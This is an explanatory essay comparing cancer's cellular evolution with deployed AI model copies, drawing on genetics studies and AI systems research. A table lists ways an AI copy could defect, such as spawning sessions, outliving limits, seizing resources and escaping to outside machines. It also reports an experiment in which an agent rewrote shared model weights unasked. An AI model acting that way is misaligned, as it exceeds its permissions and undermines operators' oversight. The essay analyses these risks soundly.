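# Where the comparison between cancer cells and deployed copies of an AI model fails

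## What is being compared when AI copies are likened to cells in a body?

Cancer is a disease in which some of a body's own cells multiply and spread at the expense of the rest. An AI model, such as one behind a chatbot or software agent, is a large file of numbers that a developer trains and then runs in many sessions at once. In both cases, many nearly identical units derive from one original and normally work for something larger than themselves. Some writers on AI safety have therefore used cancer to predict how AI systems might turn against the people they serve. They suggest that a few copies would change, escape notice, multiply, and eventually overwhelm the defences. Judging that prediction requires a fairly precise understanding of how cancer develops and what a "copy" of an AI model is.

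### From one egg to a body

A human body starts as a single fertilised egg. The egg and its descendants divide repeatedly, and each cell copies its whole genome, the DNA sequence that carries inherited information, before it divides. An adult has tens of trillions of cells. Red blood cells discard their DNA as they mature, but the others carry the same genome as the egg, apart from scattered errors. A nerve cell and a liver cell look and behave differently because they use different parts of that genome.

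Only a few of these cells can have descendants that outlive the body. They belong to the germline, the line of cells that leads to eggs and sperm. All the rest are somatic cells, whose descendants die with the body. A skin cell that ignored every signal and divided without limit would fill some tissue and then perish with its host. (A handful of contagious cancers, such as the one that spreads among Tasmanian devils through bites, are the exception.)

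The skin cell's genes reach the next generation through the germline, which carries the same genes. Under Hamilton's rule, an inequality from evolutionary biology, a gene for helping tends to spread when *r* × *b* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is the relatedness between them. For full siblings, *r* is one half. For two cells from the same egg, it is 1, so selection tends to favor restraint whenever the body gains more than the cell loses. *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer* (Maley, Boddy and colleagues, 2025) also points out that when daughter cells remain side by side after division, cooperators mostly meet other cooperators, which allows stable cooperation to evolve.

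That reasoning holds over many generations of bodies. Within one body, over a few decades, selection favors the cells that leave more descendants, including mutants that divide too often, even though their lines will eventually die out. This is why *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes a working body as one that suppresses fitness at the level of the cell, where fitness means success in leaving descendants. Cells vary by accident, and accidents that speed up division become more common because the cells carrying them leave more descendants. People sometimes say that every cell has a standing incentive to turn cancerous, but this is loose wording, because a healthy cell has nothing to gain from cancer and cannot want it.

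### How a cell becomes a tumour

In tissues such as the linings of the mouth and gullet, chemical damage and copying errors change roughly 20 to 40 letters of a cell's DNA every year. Most of these mutations don't affect how the cell behaves, but its daughters inherit them all, along with every mutation it inherited from its own ancestors. Occasionally a mutation changes a gene that helps control whether a cell divides, matures or dies, and the cell's descendants begin to outgrow their neighbours. Biologists call this a driver mutation. A group of cells descended from one cell is a clone, and a tissue's make-up shifts as some clones outgrow others. This is selection, the same process that shapes species, on a much shorter timescale. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Athena Aktipis on why cancer is actually one of the fundamental phenomena*, Aktipis suggested thinking of one day in a cell's life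 as at least ten years in a human's.

A mutant cell needs only a very small advantage for its descendants, called a clone, to spread. In the lining of the oesophagus, the tube from mouth to stomach, cells wear away at the surface and dividing cells below replace them. To keep the tissue the same size, each division must leave on average one daughter that goes on dividing and one that matures and dies. Suppose a mutation raises the average number of daughters that go on dividing from 1 to 1.02, an invented figure. After 100 rounds of division, the clone will have about seven times (1.02¹⁰⁰) as many dividing cells as it started with, while an unmutated line will on average have stayed the same size. In *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age*, Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues (2018) consider a shift from maturing towards dividing a plausible source of the mutant clones'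 advantage.

One driver mutation seldom causes cancer. On the traditional model, a single cell has to acquire several, which becomes more likely as clones grow. If each cell in a clone of *N* cells with one driver has a probability *u* per year of acquiring a second, the clone has a yearly chance of roughly *N* × *u* of producing a cell with both, as long as that number is small. Martincorena (2019), in *Somatic mutation and clonal expansions in human tissues*, argues that the small size of most clones helps protect people, since most cells in healthy tissue carry one driver or none. Aktipis and colleagues reserve the word "cancer" for the end of this process, when an abnormal growth has broken through the membrane that bounds its tissue or has spread to a distant site.

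Until about a decade ago, nobody could measure how far this process runs in healthy people, because the mutations sit in small patches of cells that ordinary sequencing misses. In the 2018 study, Martincorena and colleagues took oesophagus lining from nine deceased organ donors aged 20 to 75, cut it into 844 pieces of two square millimetres each, and deeply sequenced 74 cancer genes in every piece. The tissue looked normal under the microscope, but cells from donors in their twenties carried at least several hundred mutations each, and cells from the oldest donors carried more than 2,000. A 2026 review, *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Molecular Continuity in Pathogenesis of Squamous Cell Carcinoma*, puts the rate at about 40 new mutations per cell per year.

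Mutation alone could produce those totals, so the team needed a way to detect selection. They compared DNA changes that alter the protein a gene encodes with changes that don't. If altering the protein made no difference to a cell's success, the ratio of the two kinds in detectable clones, adjusted for how often each arises by chance, would be 1. Across the 74 genes, the ratio was about 2.2 for mutations that swap one building block of the protein and about 8.6 for those that cut it short. A ratio of 2.2 means that for every 2.2 mutations observed, 1 would have appeared anyway and 1.2, or 55 per cent, were detectable only because of selection. The same calculation for 8.6 gives 88 per cent. Fourteen genes showed clear selection when tested individually. In the middle-aged and elderly donors, mutations in the gene *NOTCH1* affected between 12 and 80 per cent of cells. Phil Jones, who helped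 to lead the work, said in the Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Mutant cells colonise our tissues over our lifetime* that by middle age a person probably has more mutant than normal cells in this tissue.

Nine donors is a small sample, and the oesophagus might be unusual. In *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale*, Lawson, Abascal and colleagues (2025) analysed cheek swabs that 1,042 volunteers had sent in by post. Their sequencing method makes fewer than five errors per billion letters and can detect a mutation from a single molecule of DNA. They estimated about 23 new single-letter mutations per cell per year, and about 62,000 driver mutations across all the samples. In older volunteers, 10 to 20 per cent of the mouth-lining cells carried at least one driver mutation, a lower density than in the oesophagus, and most of the clones were tiny. Even at birth, a blood cell from the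 umbilical cord already carries 60 to 80 mutations.

These studies also show that a mutant clone can take over much of a tissue without doing obvious harm. *NOTCH1* mutations are several times more common in normal middle-aged oesophagus than in oesophageal cancers, of which only about 10 per cent have them. Abby, Dentro and colleagues (2023), in *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium*, found that the mutations help clones to spread through normal tissue but impair the growth of tumours. *TP53*, by contrast, is mutated in over 90 per cent of squamous cancers but only a minority of normal cells. A mutation that helps a clone spread may therefore even make cancer less likely. Comparisons between cancer cells and AI copies need to distinguish how widely a copy spreads from whether it does harm.

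### The forms of cooperation that cancer breaks

Aktipis and colleagues surveyed reports of cancer and cancer-like growths across animals, plants, fungi and algae, lineages in which complex bodies evolved independently. They identified five kinds of cooperation that every such body needs and that tumours undermine. Cells limit their division, die when damaged or no longer needed, specialise, share oxygen and nutrients, and maintain the material around them by clearing waste and preserving the protein scaffolding that gives tissue its shape. Failure to specialise appeared in every form of multicellular life, so Aktipis and colleagues suspected that cancer researchers had underrated it.

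Ten years later Maley and colleagues, including Aktipis, revised the list. Single-celled organisms already control their division in response to their surroundings, and bacteria living in films build shared channels and take on different roles. Maley and colleagues argue that bodies evolved a way to regulate such behaviour through signals from the group and for the group's benefit, so "inhibiting division" was too narrow a description of the first item. They also added a sixth item, staying close together, which breaks down when a tumour invades and spreads. Cells that stay together cannot move away from a cheater, so the body has to find and remove it on the spot. This need probably helped to drive the evolution of immune systems.

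The table lists the six items beside their nearest equivalents in a deployment of AI copies. The right-hand column extends the biologists' list, which covers only living things.

| Form of cooperation | What a tumour cell does | What an AI copy would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated division | Divides when the tissue needs no new cells | Launch further sessions without permission |
| Controlled death | Survives damage that should trigger self-destruction | Keep itself running after its task or time limit ends |
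| Division of labour | Fails to mature into a working cell type | Drop its assigned role, such as checking other copies' work |
| Sharing of resources | Draws in new blood vessels and takes up extra nutrients | Take more computing time, money or access than its task needs |
| Upkeep of the surroundings | Breaks down the scaffolding around it | Corrupt files or records that other copies and people rely on |
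| Staying together | Detaches, invades and settles elsewhere | Move to machines outside its operator's control |

Cells and AI copies differ in where the controls that stop them are located. The comparison hides this difference, though the two match closely enough to explain its appeal. A damaged cell contains much of the machinery that makes it destroy itself. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Aktipis described how information about a cell's condition converges on *TP53*, so one destructive mutation there can disable the check, and all the cell's descendants inherit the fault. An AI session usually ends because ordinary software outside the model ends it. A copy that "wanted" to continue would still need a way around that software.

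Aktipis and colleagues define cheating as a breach of shared rules that gives the cheater a fitness advantage, but they do not mean a strategy that evolved for that purpose. An AI copy that quietly sabotaged its task and left no successors would not be a cheater in this sense, however much damage it did. Defection is a broader term for acting against the larger system one belongs to. An AI copy might defect knowingly, which a cell cannot do.

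### Weights, context and copies

The weights are the part of an AI model most like a genome. They are the stored numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. During training, a computer program repeatedly compares the model's output with what the developer wants and adjusts the weights so that the next output scores a little better. Once satisfied, the developer normally stops adjusting the weights and deploys the finished file.

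A language model takes in text in small pieces and uses its weights to calculate a probability for every possible next piece. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer version. This process doesn't change the weights. The model's input at any given moment is called its context, which can include the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, files, the results of tools such as a web search, and notes from earlier work.

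A copy here means one running session of a model. A single set of weights loaded on a group of machines can serve many sessions at once, so a new session does not require a new duplicate of the file. Sessions also do not ordinarily descend from one another as cells do. A cell in an old person's esophagus comes from a long series of divisions and has inherited the errors made in each, while the latest session of a model uses the same stored numbers as the first. A family tree of sessions would therefore look more like a star, with each session connected directly to the original weights, than like the repeatedly branching tree of a body's cells.

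Context affects how a copy of an AI model behaves, somewhat as location in the body affects what a cell becomes. Cells with the same genome become nerve cells in one place and liver cells in another, and copies with the same weights can act as a patient tutor or a terse programming assistant, depending on their instructions. Some differences between tumour cells likewise do not come from mutations.

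Two sessions can also be "the same AI" in several senses, which a post on the forum LessWrong, *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”*, separates:

- **Weights.** Two sessions may use exactly the same numbers, or may use two models that developers adapted from one original by further training. The first is the sense in which copies of a model are identical.
- **Context and activations.** Activations are the intermediate results a model computes as it reads. If a model writes some code and then, in the same session, receives an instruction to look for flaws in it, the reviewer works from the author's own activations, including any hidden signal they contain. A new instruction placed at the very start of the text forces the model to compute them afresh.
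- **Memory.** Sessions that write to and read from one store of notes have a common base of knowledge and can hold to a common plan.
- **Reward and role in training.** Training may have rewarded two sessions for a joint result, or each for its own. It may also have shaped a model differently for writing code and for criticising it, so that the two kinds of session behave like two agents.

A reader's comment under the post adds a further sense, whether the AI itself treats another session as "itself" and cooperates accordingly.

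Most of these distinctions hardly arise for cells. Two neighbouring cells share a genome and a blood supply but no written record. For AI copies, the different senses refer to different things, and the choice of sense affects what the cancer comparison can mean. A single session is short and ordinarily leaves no offspring. A chain of sessions in which each reads the notes of the last is a better candidate for the comparison because it passes something on, although it passes on only text and the weights stay the same.

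### The argument from cancer to AI

Writers who compare AI to cancer differ on what corresponds to the body. The online essay *superintelligence is cancer* likens a single overwhelmingly capable AI to a tumour, and the rest of life to the tissue it would displace. The essay does not conclude that biology makes this outcome inevitable. It notes that living things still consist of ordinary cells that undergo programmed death, even though a cancerous variant has an advantage over them. The essay compares AI as a whole to a cancer as a whole, and the comparison depends little on a model running as many copies.

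Copies matter much more in *thought cancer in autonomous swarms*, a LessWrong post about humanoid robots that build other robots, in which each robot stands for a cell. The post conjectures, without evidence from real systems, that in any such swarm some robot will eventually abandon the common goal without its guardians noticing, and that if it can also build others like itself, it will starve the rest of resources before the swarm's defences respond. The post lists four ways this could start: sensory input unlike anything in training, corruption of the blueprint from which robots build new ones, a robot that runs too long without a reset, and deliberate attack. Only the corrupted blueprint closely resembles mutation. The post also describes one robot altering the goals of its neighbours, which is more like infection, because cancer ordinarily spreads through the descendants of cancerous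 cells.

In *Evolutionary AI Control*, Cadotte (2026) thinks about AI agents that copy themselves by drawing on how bodies regulate which cells reproduce and how that regulation fails in cancer.

The most careful version of the comparison appeared in a 2026 online debate about whether pausing AI development would help. It starts with the conditions for natural selection and then turns to cancer. Its proponent concedes that a model's weights are normally frozen, which leaves little variation for selection to act on, and that models pass on traits slowly, when developers build the next model from what worked in the last. The proponent worries that this could speed up, because models might become much better at passing condensed information between sessions, or developers might unfreeze the weights by letting deployed models keep learning. On this argument, safeguards would then hold for a while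 and eventually wear out, as the body's defences do in anyone who lives long enough. A pause would give people more time, as chemotherapy often does, but wouldn't remove the cause.

Stripped of its details, the argument that runs from tumours to AI copies has four premises:

1. Some units change while the others stay as they were.
2. The changed units defect separately and without foresight.
3. Their descendants inherit the change, and the changed kind multiplies.
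4. Whoever is in charge of the system cannot see the change until it has grown.

For cancer all four are broadly true, although the last has exceptions, since screening does find some tumours early. The oesophagus and mouth studies document the first and third, and the tissue's normal appearance under the microscope illustrates the fourth. From all four, one may infer that trouble will start small and in a few places, that it will become more likely with time and with the number of units, and that the people overseeing the system will usually notice it late. If the same holds for AI, no safeguard lasts for ever, but the first defections should be weak and isolated, which would give people a chance to learn before the serious ones come.

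A body consists of the cells that cooperate within it, whereas AI copies are supposed to serve people, who are not copies of the model. The copies could therefore cooperate perfectly with one another and still act against the people they serve, which has no close parallel in healthy tissue.

A difference between cancer cells and AI copies matters only if the conclusion being drawn depends on the feature that the copies lack. Cells run on sugar, for example, but nobody thinks this matters to the comparison. To test a conclusion, one identifies the features of cancer it depends on and checks whether AI copies have each of them. If a feature is missing, something else may do the same job, in which case the conclusion survives in an altered form. If nothing does, cancer doesn't support the conclusion, which might still be true for other reasons.

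The argument that more cells mean more cancer risk assumes that each cell turns cancerous independently of the others. If each of *N* cells does so with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With *p* at one in a million, that chance is about 63 per cent for a million cells, and with ten million cells it is almost certain that at least one will turn. Copies of an AI model lack this independence, so the same reasoning does not carry over to them. If a million copies share a flaw in their weights and all receive the input that triggers it, they may all fail together, and if none receives it, the flaw stays hidden in all of them. The number of copies then matters mainly through the variety of situations they meet.

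Frozen weights are a harder case because they remove the closest equivalent of mutation, and with it the most direct way to meet the first and third premises. But those premises require only that units differ and that their successors inherit the differences. In a body, DNA meets both requirements. In an AI deployment, notes, files and later rounds of training might partly meet them, even if no weight ever changed by accident.

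## Can the weights of a deployed model mutate?

Ordinary use does not change a deployed model's weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives the example of telling a chatbot that it did a good job, which has no effect on the weights it runs on. A developer may, however, later train a new model on old conversations.

### From loading to shutdown

The finished weights are stored in one or more files, which serve as the master copy. When an operator brings a machine into service, software copies the weights from these files into the memory of the machine's GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI. That copy stays in memory from one session to the next.

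A session begins when a request arrives. The software turns the text into numbers and sends them through the model's layers. Each layer's weights multiply the numbers coming in, and the results go on to the next layer. Engineers call this a forward pass. During a forward pass, the machine only reads the weights. It saves intermediate results so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new word, but it writes them to a separate part of memory. When the session ends, the software frees that memory for other sessions to use.

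Training adds two steps after the forward pass. One program computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would have affected the score, and another program, the optimizer, uses it to change the weights. Serving software normally runs only forward passes (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*).

A dividing cell, by contrast, has no master copy to work from, so copying errors build up. Suppose each round of copying introduces a particular error with a small probability *e*. After *n* successive divisions, a cell carries that error with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ, or roughly *n* × *e*. If loading a model had the same error rate, the thousandth loaded copy would carry the error with probability *e*, the same as the first, because each copy is made from the master.

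Operators can also check each copy against the master using a checksum, a short number computed from the whole file. With a good checksum, changing a single bit of the file almost certainly changes the number, so software can detect a altered copy and load it again. Cells also proofread their DNA well, but they do it by comparing one strand with the other, so once both strands carry a mistake, the cell has no record of the original sequence.

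### Bit flips and faulty chips

Hardware faults are the nearest thing to a random mutation in a running model. A stray particle can flip a bit in memory and change one weight. A worn or badly made circuit can also multiply incorrectly while the weights stay correct.

Most faults do no lasting damage. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard classification with four outcomes. A fault may be benign, leaving the program's output unaffected, or corrected, meaning that protective circuits detect and repair it. The hardware may also detect an error that it cannot repair. In silent data corruption, the fourth outcome, the output is wrong and the hardware reports no error.

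Silent corruption is rare, but it does occur in large training runs. Tung and colleagues cite reports that it caused 1.4 per cent of the unexpected GPU interruptions when Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,000 GPUs, and that it occurred every week or two when Google trained Gemini. Training uses thousands of chips for one calculation, so these rates don't apply directly to a single copy answering questions. If, for illustration, 10,000 chips had one such event a week between them, a copy running on eight of those chips would be affected about once every 24 years on average, while an operator running all 10,000 would still see one event a week.

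Tung and colleagues simulated a data-centre GPU at the level of individual logic gates to learn what such errors look like. They forced one gate at a time to stick at 0 or 1, ran 63 small test programs, and recorded about 25,000 cases of silent corruption. Roughly half of the corrupted values were zero, and another 48 per cent were wrong but looked like ordinary numbers. Only about 1 per cent were infinities or "not a number" codes, which software can easily screen for.

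The simulated faults were permanent defects, so a chip with one would keep causing errors in every copy that ran on it. Such a defect is more like a local toxin than a mutation, because it affects copies only while they run on that chip. Flipped weights last a little longer than a wrong sum, but they too are confined to one machine's memory. When the operator restarts the machine, the software reloads the weights from the master copy, which removes the error.

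The effect of corrupted weights on a model's behaviour depends on the size of the damage. Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix in each of several models with random noise 200 times as large as the normal spread of the values. Their largest model, which has 27 billion weights, then solved almost none of its test problems. They chose severe damage on purpose, and a single flipped bit will often make no visible difference. Neither kind of damage can act as a driver mutation, because the damaged copy has no descendants.

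The effect of a hardware fault during training can carry forward, because each training step starts from the weights left by the previous step, much as each cell division starts from the parent cell's DNA. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected faults into the matrix multiplications of small language models during training, the largest with 1.3 billion weights. Some faults caused a brief spike in the error score, and others had a lasting effect on how the weights developed. Recomputing the latest step whenever a detector raised an alarm largely fixed the problem. If the detector missed a fault and the developer released the resulting model, every copy would carry the fault's effect. To reach every copy, a hardware error normally has to occur before the master copy is finished.

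### Where weights do change

Developers change weights deliberately all the time. In fine-tuning, they take a finished model and train it further on a smaller set of examples, perhaps legal documents or polite refusals. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes the result as a family tree. In slightly simplified notation,

θ(child) = FT(θ(parent), *D*),

where θ stands for a model's weights, *D* for the new training data and FT for the fine-tuning procedure. The child starts with all of its parent's weights and then departs from them. This is real descent with heritable variation, between models and not between the sessions of one model.

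Another method uses fewer computing resources. It leaves the original file unchanged and stores the change in a small add-on file called an adapter. In one common design, the machine replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is tall and thin and *A* is short and wide. If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. A *B* with eight columns and an *A* with eight rows together hold 64,000, or 0.4 per cent of that. An operator can keep one copy of the original weights in memory and attach a different adapter for each customer, so two sessions on the same machine may in effect run on different weights.

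The largest model families descend from openly released models, which anyone can download and adapt. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced descent among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. One modest family, which began with IBM's Granite 3.1, had 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from the base model. Five of these were fine-tunes and 13 were quantizations, whose weights are rounded more coarsely so that they run on cheaper hardware. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had further derivatives.

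Laufer and colleagues used methods from genetics to study models on Hugging Face, and found that models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite. If each child differed from its parent in *d* random places, two siblings would differ from each other in up to 2*d* places. Fine-tuned children tend to change in the same direction, presumably because the people who adapt a model want similar things from it. Some of these changes are also very frequent by biological standards. The two models had different listed tasks in 23 per cent of parent–child pairs, and different licences in 15 per cent.

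These figures describe the models' labels and documentation, since Laufer and colleagues did not measure the weights. A licence can change while the weights stay the same, and sibling models may look alike partly because their makers used the same software to generate the documentation. The study does establish descent on a very large scale, with people choosing most of the changes, which is closer to dog breeding than to the slow accumulation of errors in an oesophagus.

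Commercial developers more often replace a model outright. They train a new version and point the serving software at its master copy, and every new session then uses it. Bodies have no equivalent process, and the old and new weights need never compete the way mutant and normal cells do.

In all these cases a person decides to change the weights. In September 2026 the security company Irregular published *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, which reports an experiment in which a copy of a model changed the weights without being told to. One copy of an openly available model worked as a coding agent, and another ran an application that translated plain requests into an invented query language called kelp. The application scored zero on test queries. Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to fix the system, without mentioning training. The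 agent traced the fault to the shared model, fine-tuned it and replaced the old version. Both jobs loaded the model from the same file, so later copies of the agent ran on the altered weights too.

Agents did this more readily when they had training tools and access to the weights, and less readily when the application offered an obvious simpler fix. They found it easier to propose the change than to complete it. In related tests, one updated model could reproduce sensitive information from its training data without access to the source, and another lost a refusal it had learned earlier.

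The agent changed the master, so every later copy received the change without any competition. A mutant cell passes its mutation only to its own descendants, which have to outgrow their neighbours to matter. The biological equivalent of the agent's change would be a skin cell altering the DNA of an egg. However, a cell can mutate without permission, while a copy can spread a change this way only if an operator has allowed it to write to the master and deploy the result.

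Two months later, Fan and colleagues had models edit their own weights without training. They gave a model a version of its own weights, graded answers to practice problems, and tools for running and testing the edited version, but blocked gradients and optimizers. The 27-billion-weight model's best edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 mathematics problems it had not seen. In five of its first eight sessions under the stricter of two procedures, it withdrew its edit and left the weights unchanged. The models with 4 and 9 billion weights did worse. They tried random changes, and the 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. Weights can therefore be improved without training, but in this experiment the improvements came from diagnosis and testing, which mutation lacks.

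### Learning while in use

All these changes happen in jobs separate from answering users. With continual learning, a model would update its weights as it works. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* contrasts this with the usual sequence, in which a developer trains a model, freezes it, evaluates it and only then deploys it. Under continual learning, the weights that passed the evaluation may no longer be the weights in use a month later.

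Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists three ways a deployed model can learn: storing memories, letting an agent revise its own instructions, and updating the weights. Only the third could count as mutation, and in late 2026 it is still mostly confined to research. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) propose a service that lets deployed language model agents learn from accumulated experience. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) tested continual learning on five years of maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations, and found cost-related measures more than 40 per cent lower than with other methods. The result is strong, but it comes from a narrow model that predicts when machines need attention, so it is little evidence about chatbots. In November 2026, Fan and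 colleagues still described a frozen language model as the normal case.

There are practical reasons to keep a deployed model's weights frozen. *Transformer* points out that if a model updated itself on every user's feedback, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning ones might make it forget its original training. Operators also save money by running many people's requests through one set of weights at once, which they could not do if each person's model had changed differently. Adapters would ease that problem. The LessWrong post *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* argues that the remaining obstacles may be smaller than they look, and warns that much AI safety research assumes frozen weights.

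If weight updates become routine, the strength of the cancer comparison will depend on how copies are updated. If one shared model learned from all users, its copies would all receive the same changes, so no lasting differences would develop between them. Lasting differences would develop if each customer's version learned separately and kept its changes, because each version would build on its own earlier changes, as clones in a tissue do. Even then, selection would require some versions to be copied more than others.

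### A flaw in the master

Freezing a model's weights prevents new flaws in them, but any flaw present at the start remains in every copy. The counterpart in a body is a mutation that was already present in the egg or sperm. The classic study of how such a mutation leads to cancer concerns retinoblastoma, a tumour of the retina that affects about one young child in 20,000.

Knudson (1971), in *Mutation and cancer*, examined 48 cases of retinoblastoma, a childhood eye cancer, together with published reports, and proposed that the disease takes two mutations, or "hits". Children with the hereditary form are born with the first hit in every cell and need only one more, in any cell of the developing retina. In children with the non-hereditary form, both hits have to occur after conception, in the same line of cells. The gene involved normally restrains growth, and each cell has two copies of it.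 One working copy is usually enough, so a tumour starts when the second copy fails.

Part of the evidence came from counting tumours. If second hits occur at random in a carrier's retinal cells, and carriers average *m* tumours each, the probability of exactly *k* tumours follows the Poisson distribution, e⁻ᵐ*m*ᵏ/*k*!. Knudson found a good fit with *m* = 3, which predicts that about 5 per cent of carriers (e⁻³) should develop no tumours. Each eye would average 1.5 tumours and have a 22 per cent chance (e⁻¹·⁵) of developing none, so about 60 per cent of carriers should have tumours in both eyes and 35 per cent in one. *The genetics of retinoblastoma* (Cowell, 1991) puts the share of carriers who never develop a tumour nearer 10 per cent, somewhat above the prediction.

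The children's ages at diagnosis supported the same conclusion. If only one more event is needed for a tumour, and it is equally likely at any moment, the fraction of cases still undiagnosed shrinks by the same proportion each month, so its logarithm falls in a straight line. If two events have to happen in turn, few tumours appear at first, because hardly any cells have had the first event, and the line bends downwards later. In *The ninth Gordon Hamilton-Fairley memorial lecture. Hereditary cancers* (1989), Knudson recalled that cases in children with tumours in both eyes, virtually all of them carriers, had followed the straight line, while cases in those with tumours in one eye, mostly non-carriers, had followed the curve.

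The same numbers give a mutation rate. Shonkwiler, Mistretta and Varma, in *A Growth and Division Model for Retinoblastoma*, let one cell double 22 times, which yields about 4.2 million retinal cells, and looked for the rate *p* per division at which 5 per cent of carriers would escape:

(1 − *p*)^(2²² − 1) = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁷.

At that rate, their model predicts about 40 cases per million among children born without a hit, close to the 30 per million they take as the observed figure. At least nine in ten carriers get the disease. Inheriting the first hit therefore raises the risk roughly 30,000-fold, even though that hit causes no tumour by itself.

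Later work largely confirmed the model. By 1986 researchers had cloned the gene, now called *RB1*, and found it damaged in many of the tumours. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Second hit impels oncogenesis of retinoblastoma*, reported direct evidence from retinal tissue they had grown from patients' stem cells. But in the cell experiments reported in *Analysis of pathogenic variants in retinoblastoma*, one *RB1* mutation had the same effect whether or not a normal copy of the gene was present, which suggests that a single hit may sometimes be enough.

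A flaw in a model's master copy is like Knudson's inherited hit. Suppose the weights cause harmful behaviour only in a rare kind of context that occurs in one session in three million. Nearly every session will look healthy, as nearly every cell in a carrier's retina does, but nine million sessions will still produce three failures on average. If the context occurred independently in each session, the number of failures would follow the same Poisson distribution as the number of tumours in carriers, but real contexts often reach many users together.

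Retinoblastoma also offers a way to tell the two kinds of fault apart. Doctors suspect an inherited mutation when tumours arise in both eyes, because a child without one would need two chance mutations in a cell of each eye, which is very unlikely. Likewise, if the same failure appears in unrelated sessions on different machines, the likely source is the master copy, and restarting the machines will not help. A failure that stays with one machine suggests a hardware fault. Models fine-tuned from the master may have the flaw too. A carrier's child has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the mutation, whereas a fine-tuned model starts with all of its parent's weights, so it has the flaw unless the further training removes it.

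The non-hereditary form of the disease has no good counterpart among AI copies, because it requires a line of cells to acquire one lasting hit and pass it on until a second occurs, which frozen weights rule out. In a retinal cell, the second hit is another permanent mutation, and all the cell's descendants inherit it and keep growing regardless of their surroundings. A copy's second hit may be only a sentence in its context. If that sentence is removed, or a new session starts without it, the same weights behave normally again, although the first hit remains.

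## Why do identical copies behave differently?

Copies of a model with the same weights can behave differently because they rarely receive the same input. Their instructions and tasks differ, and each session builds up its own history. Even when the input is the same, outputs can diverge because the software usually picks each word partly at random and because of tiny rounding differences between runs.

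### Instructions and history

The most obvious reason identical copies behave differently is that they were given different instructions, usually on purpose. Differences in their history are easier to overlook. An agent's context grows as it works through a long task, so two copies with the same instructions can have very different contexts an hour later, perhaps only because a web page loaded for one and not the other.

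A context also has a maximum length. When a long task fills it, the software commonly has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary, a step engineers call compaction. A mistake in the summary can mislead the copy for the rest of the task, because the full record is no longer in its context.

### Random choice of words

Suppose that after the words "The patient should", a model gives "rest" a probability of 0.7, "walk" 0.2 and "eat" 0.1. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1. It picks "rest" if the number is below 0.7, "walk" if it is between 0.7 and 0.9, and "eat" if it is higher. Among 1,000 copies with the same context, about 700 will continue with "rest", 200 with "walk" and 100 with "eat".

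Operators control the amount of chance with a setting called temperature, *T*. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At *T* = 0.5 it squares the probabilities, which gives 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, and rescaling then gives "rest" a probability of about 0.91. As *T* approaches 0, the probability of the most likely word approaches 1.

Small chances of divergence add up quickly. If one word has a probability of 0.99 at every step and a single alternative has 0.01, two copies pick the same word with probability 0.99² + 0.01², or about 0.98. The chance that they still match after 100 words is only about 13.5 per cent. Most of these splits only change the wording. But later words depend on earlier ones, so if one copy happens to ask the user for help and the other tries another route, the two can behave differently for the rest of their sessions.

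### Rounding

At temperature 0 there is no random draw, so copies with the same context should produce the same text, but in practice they often don't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports the results of sending one openly available model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Starting at the 103rd token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

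Identical copies behave differently because of how computers round numbers. If a machine that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the result. A server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it divides up the sums. How busy the server is can therefore shift a model's probabilities very slightly and, when two words are almost tied, change which one is more likely.

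Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time for 1,000 short requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent for a later version of the fix. That version also lets users set the "seed" that generates the random draws, so even a copy at a higher temperature repeats itself exactly when the seed stays the same.

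*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the number and type of GPUs, like batch size, change a model's answers. The effect is especially strong in models that reason at length, where a rounding difference in the first few words can lead to different reasoning and a different result. An operator who fixes the seed and holds the hardware, software and batch size constant can remove the randomness from both sampling and rounding, and any remaining difference between copies must come from their contexts. Biologists cannot do this with cells, because even two sister cells in the same dish receive slightly different amounts of each protein when their mother divides.

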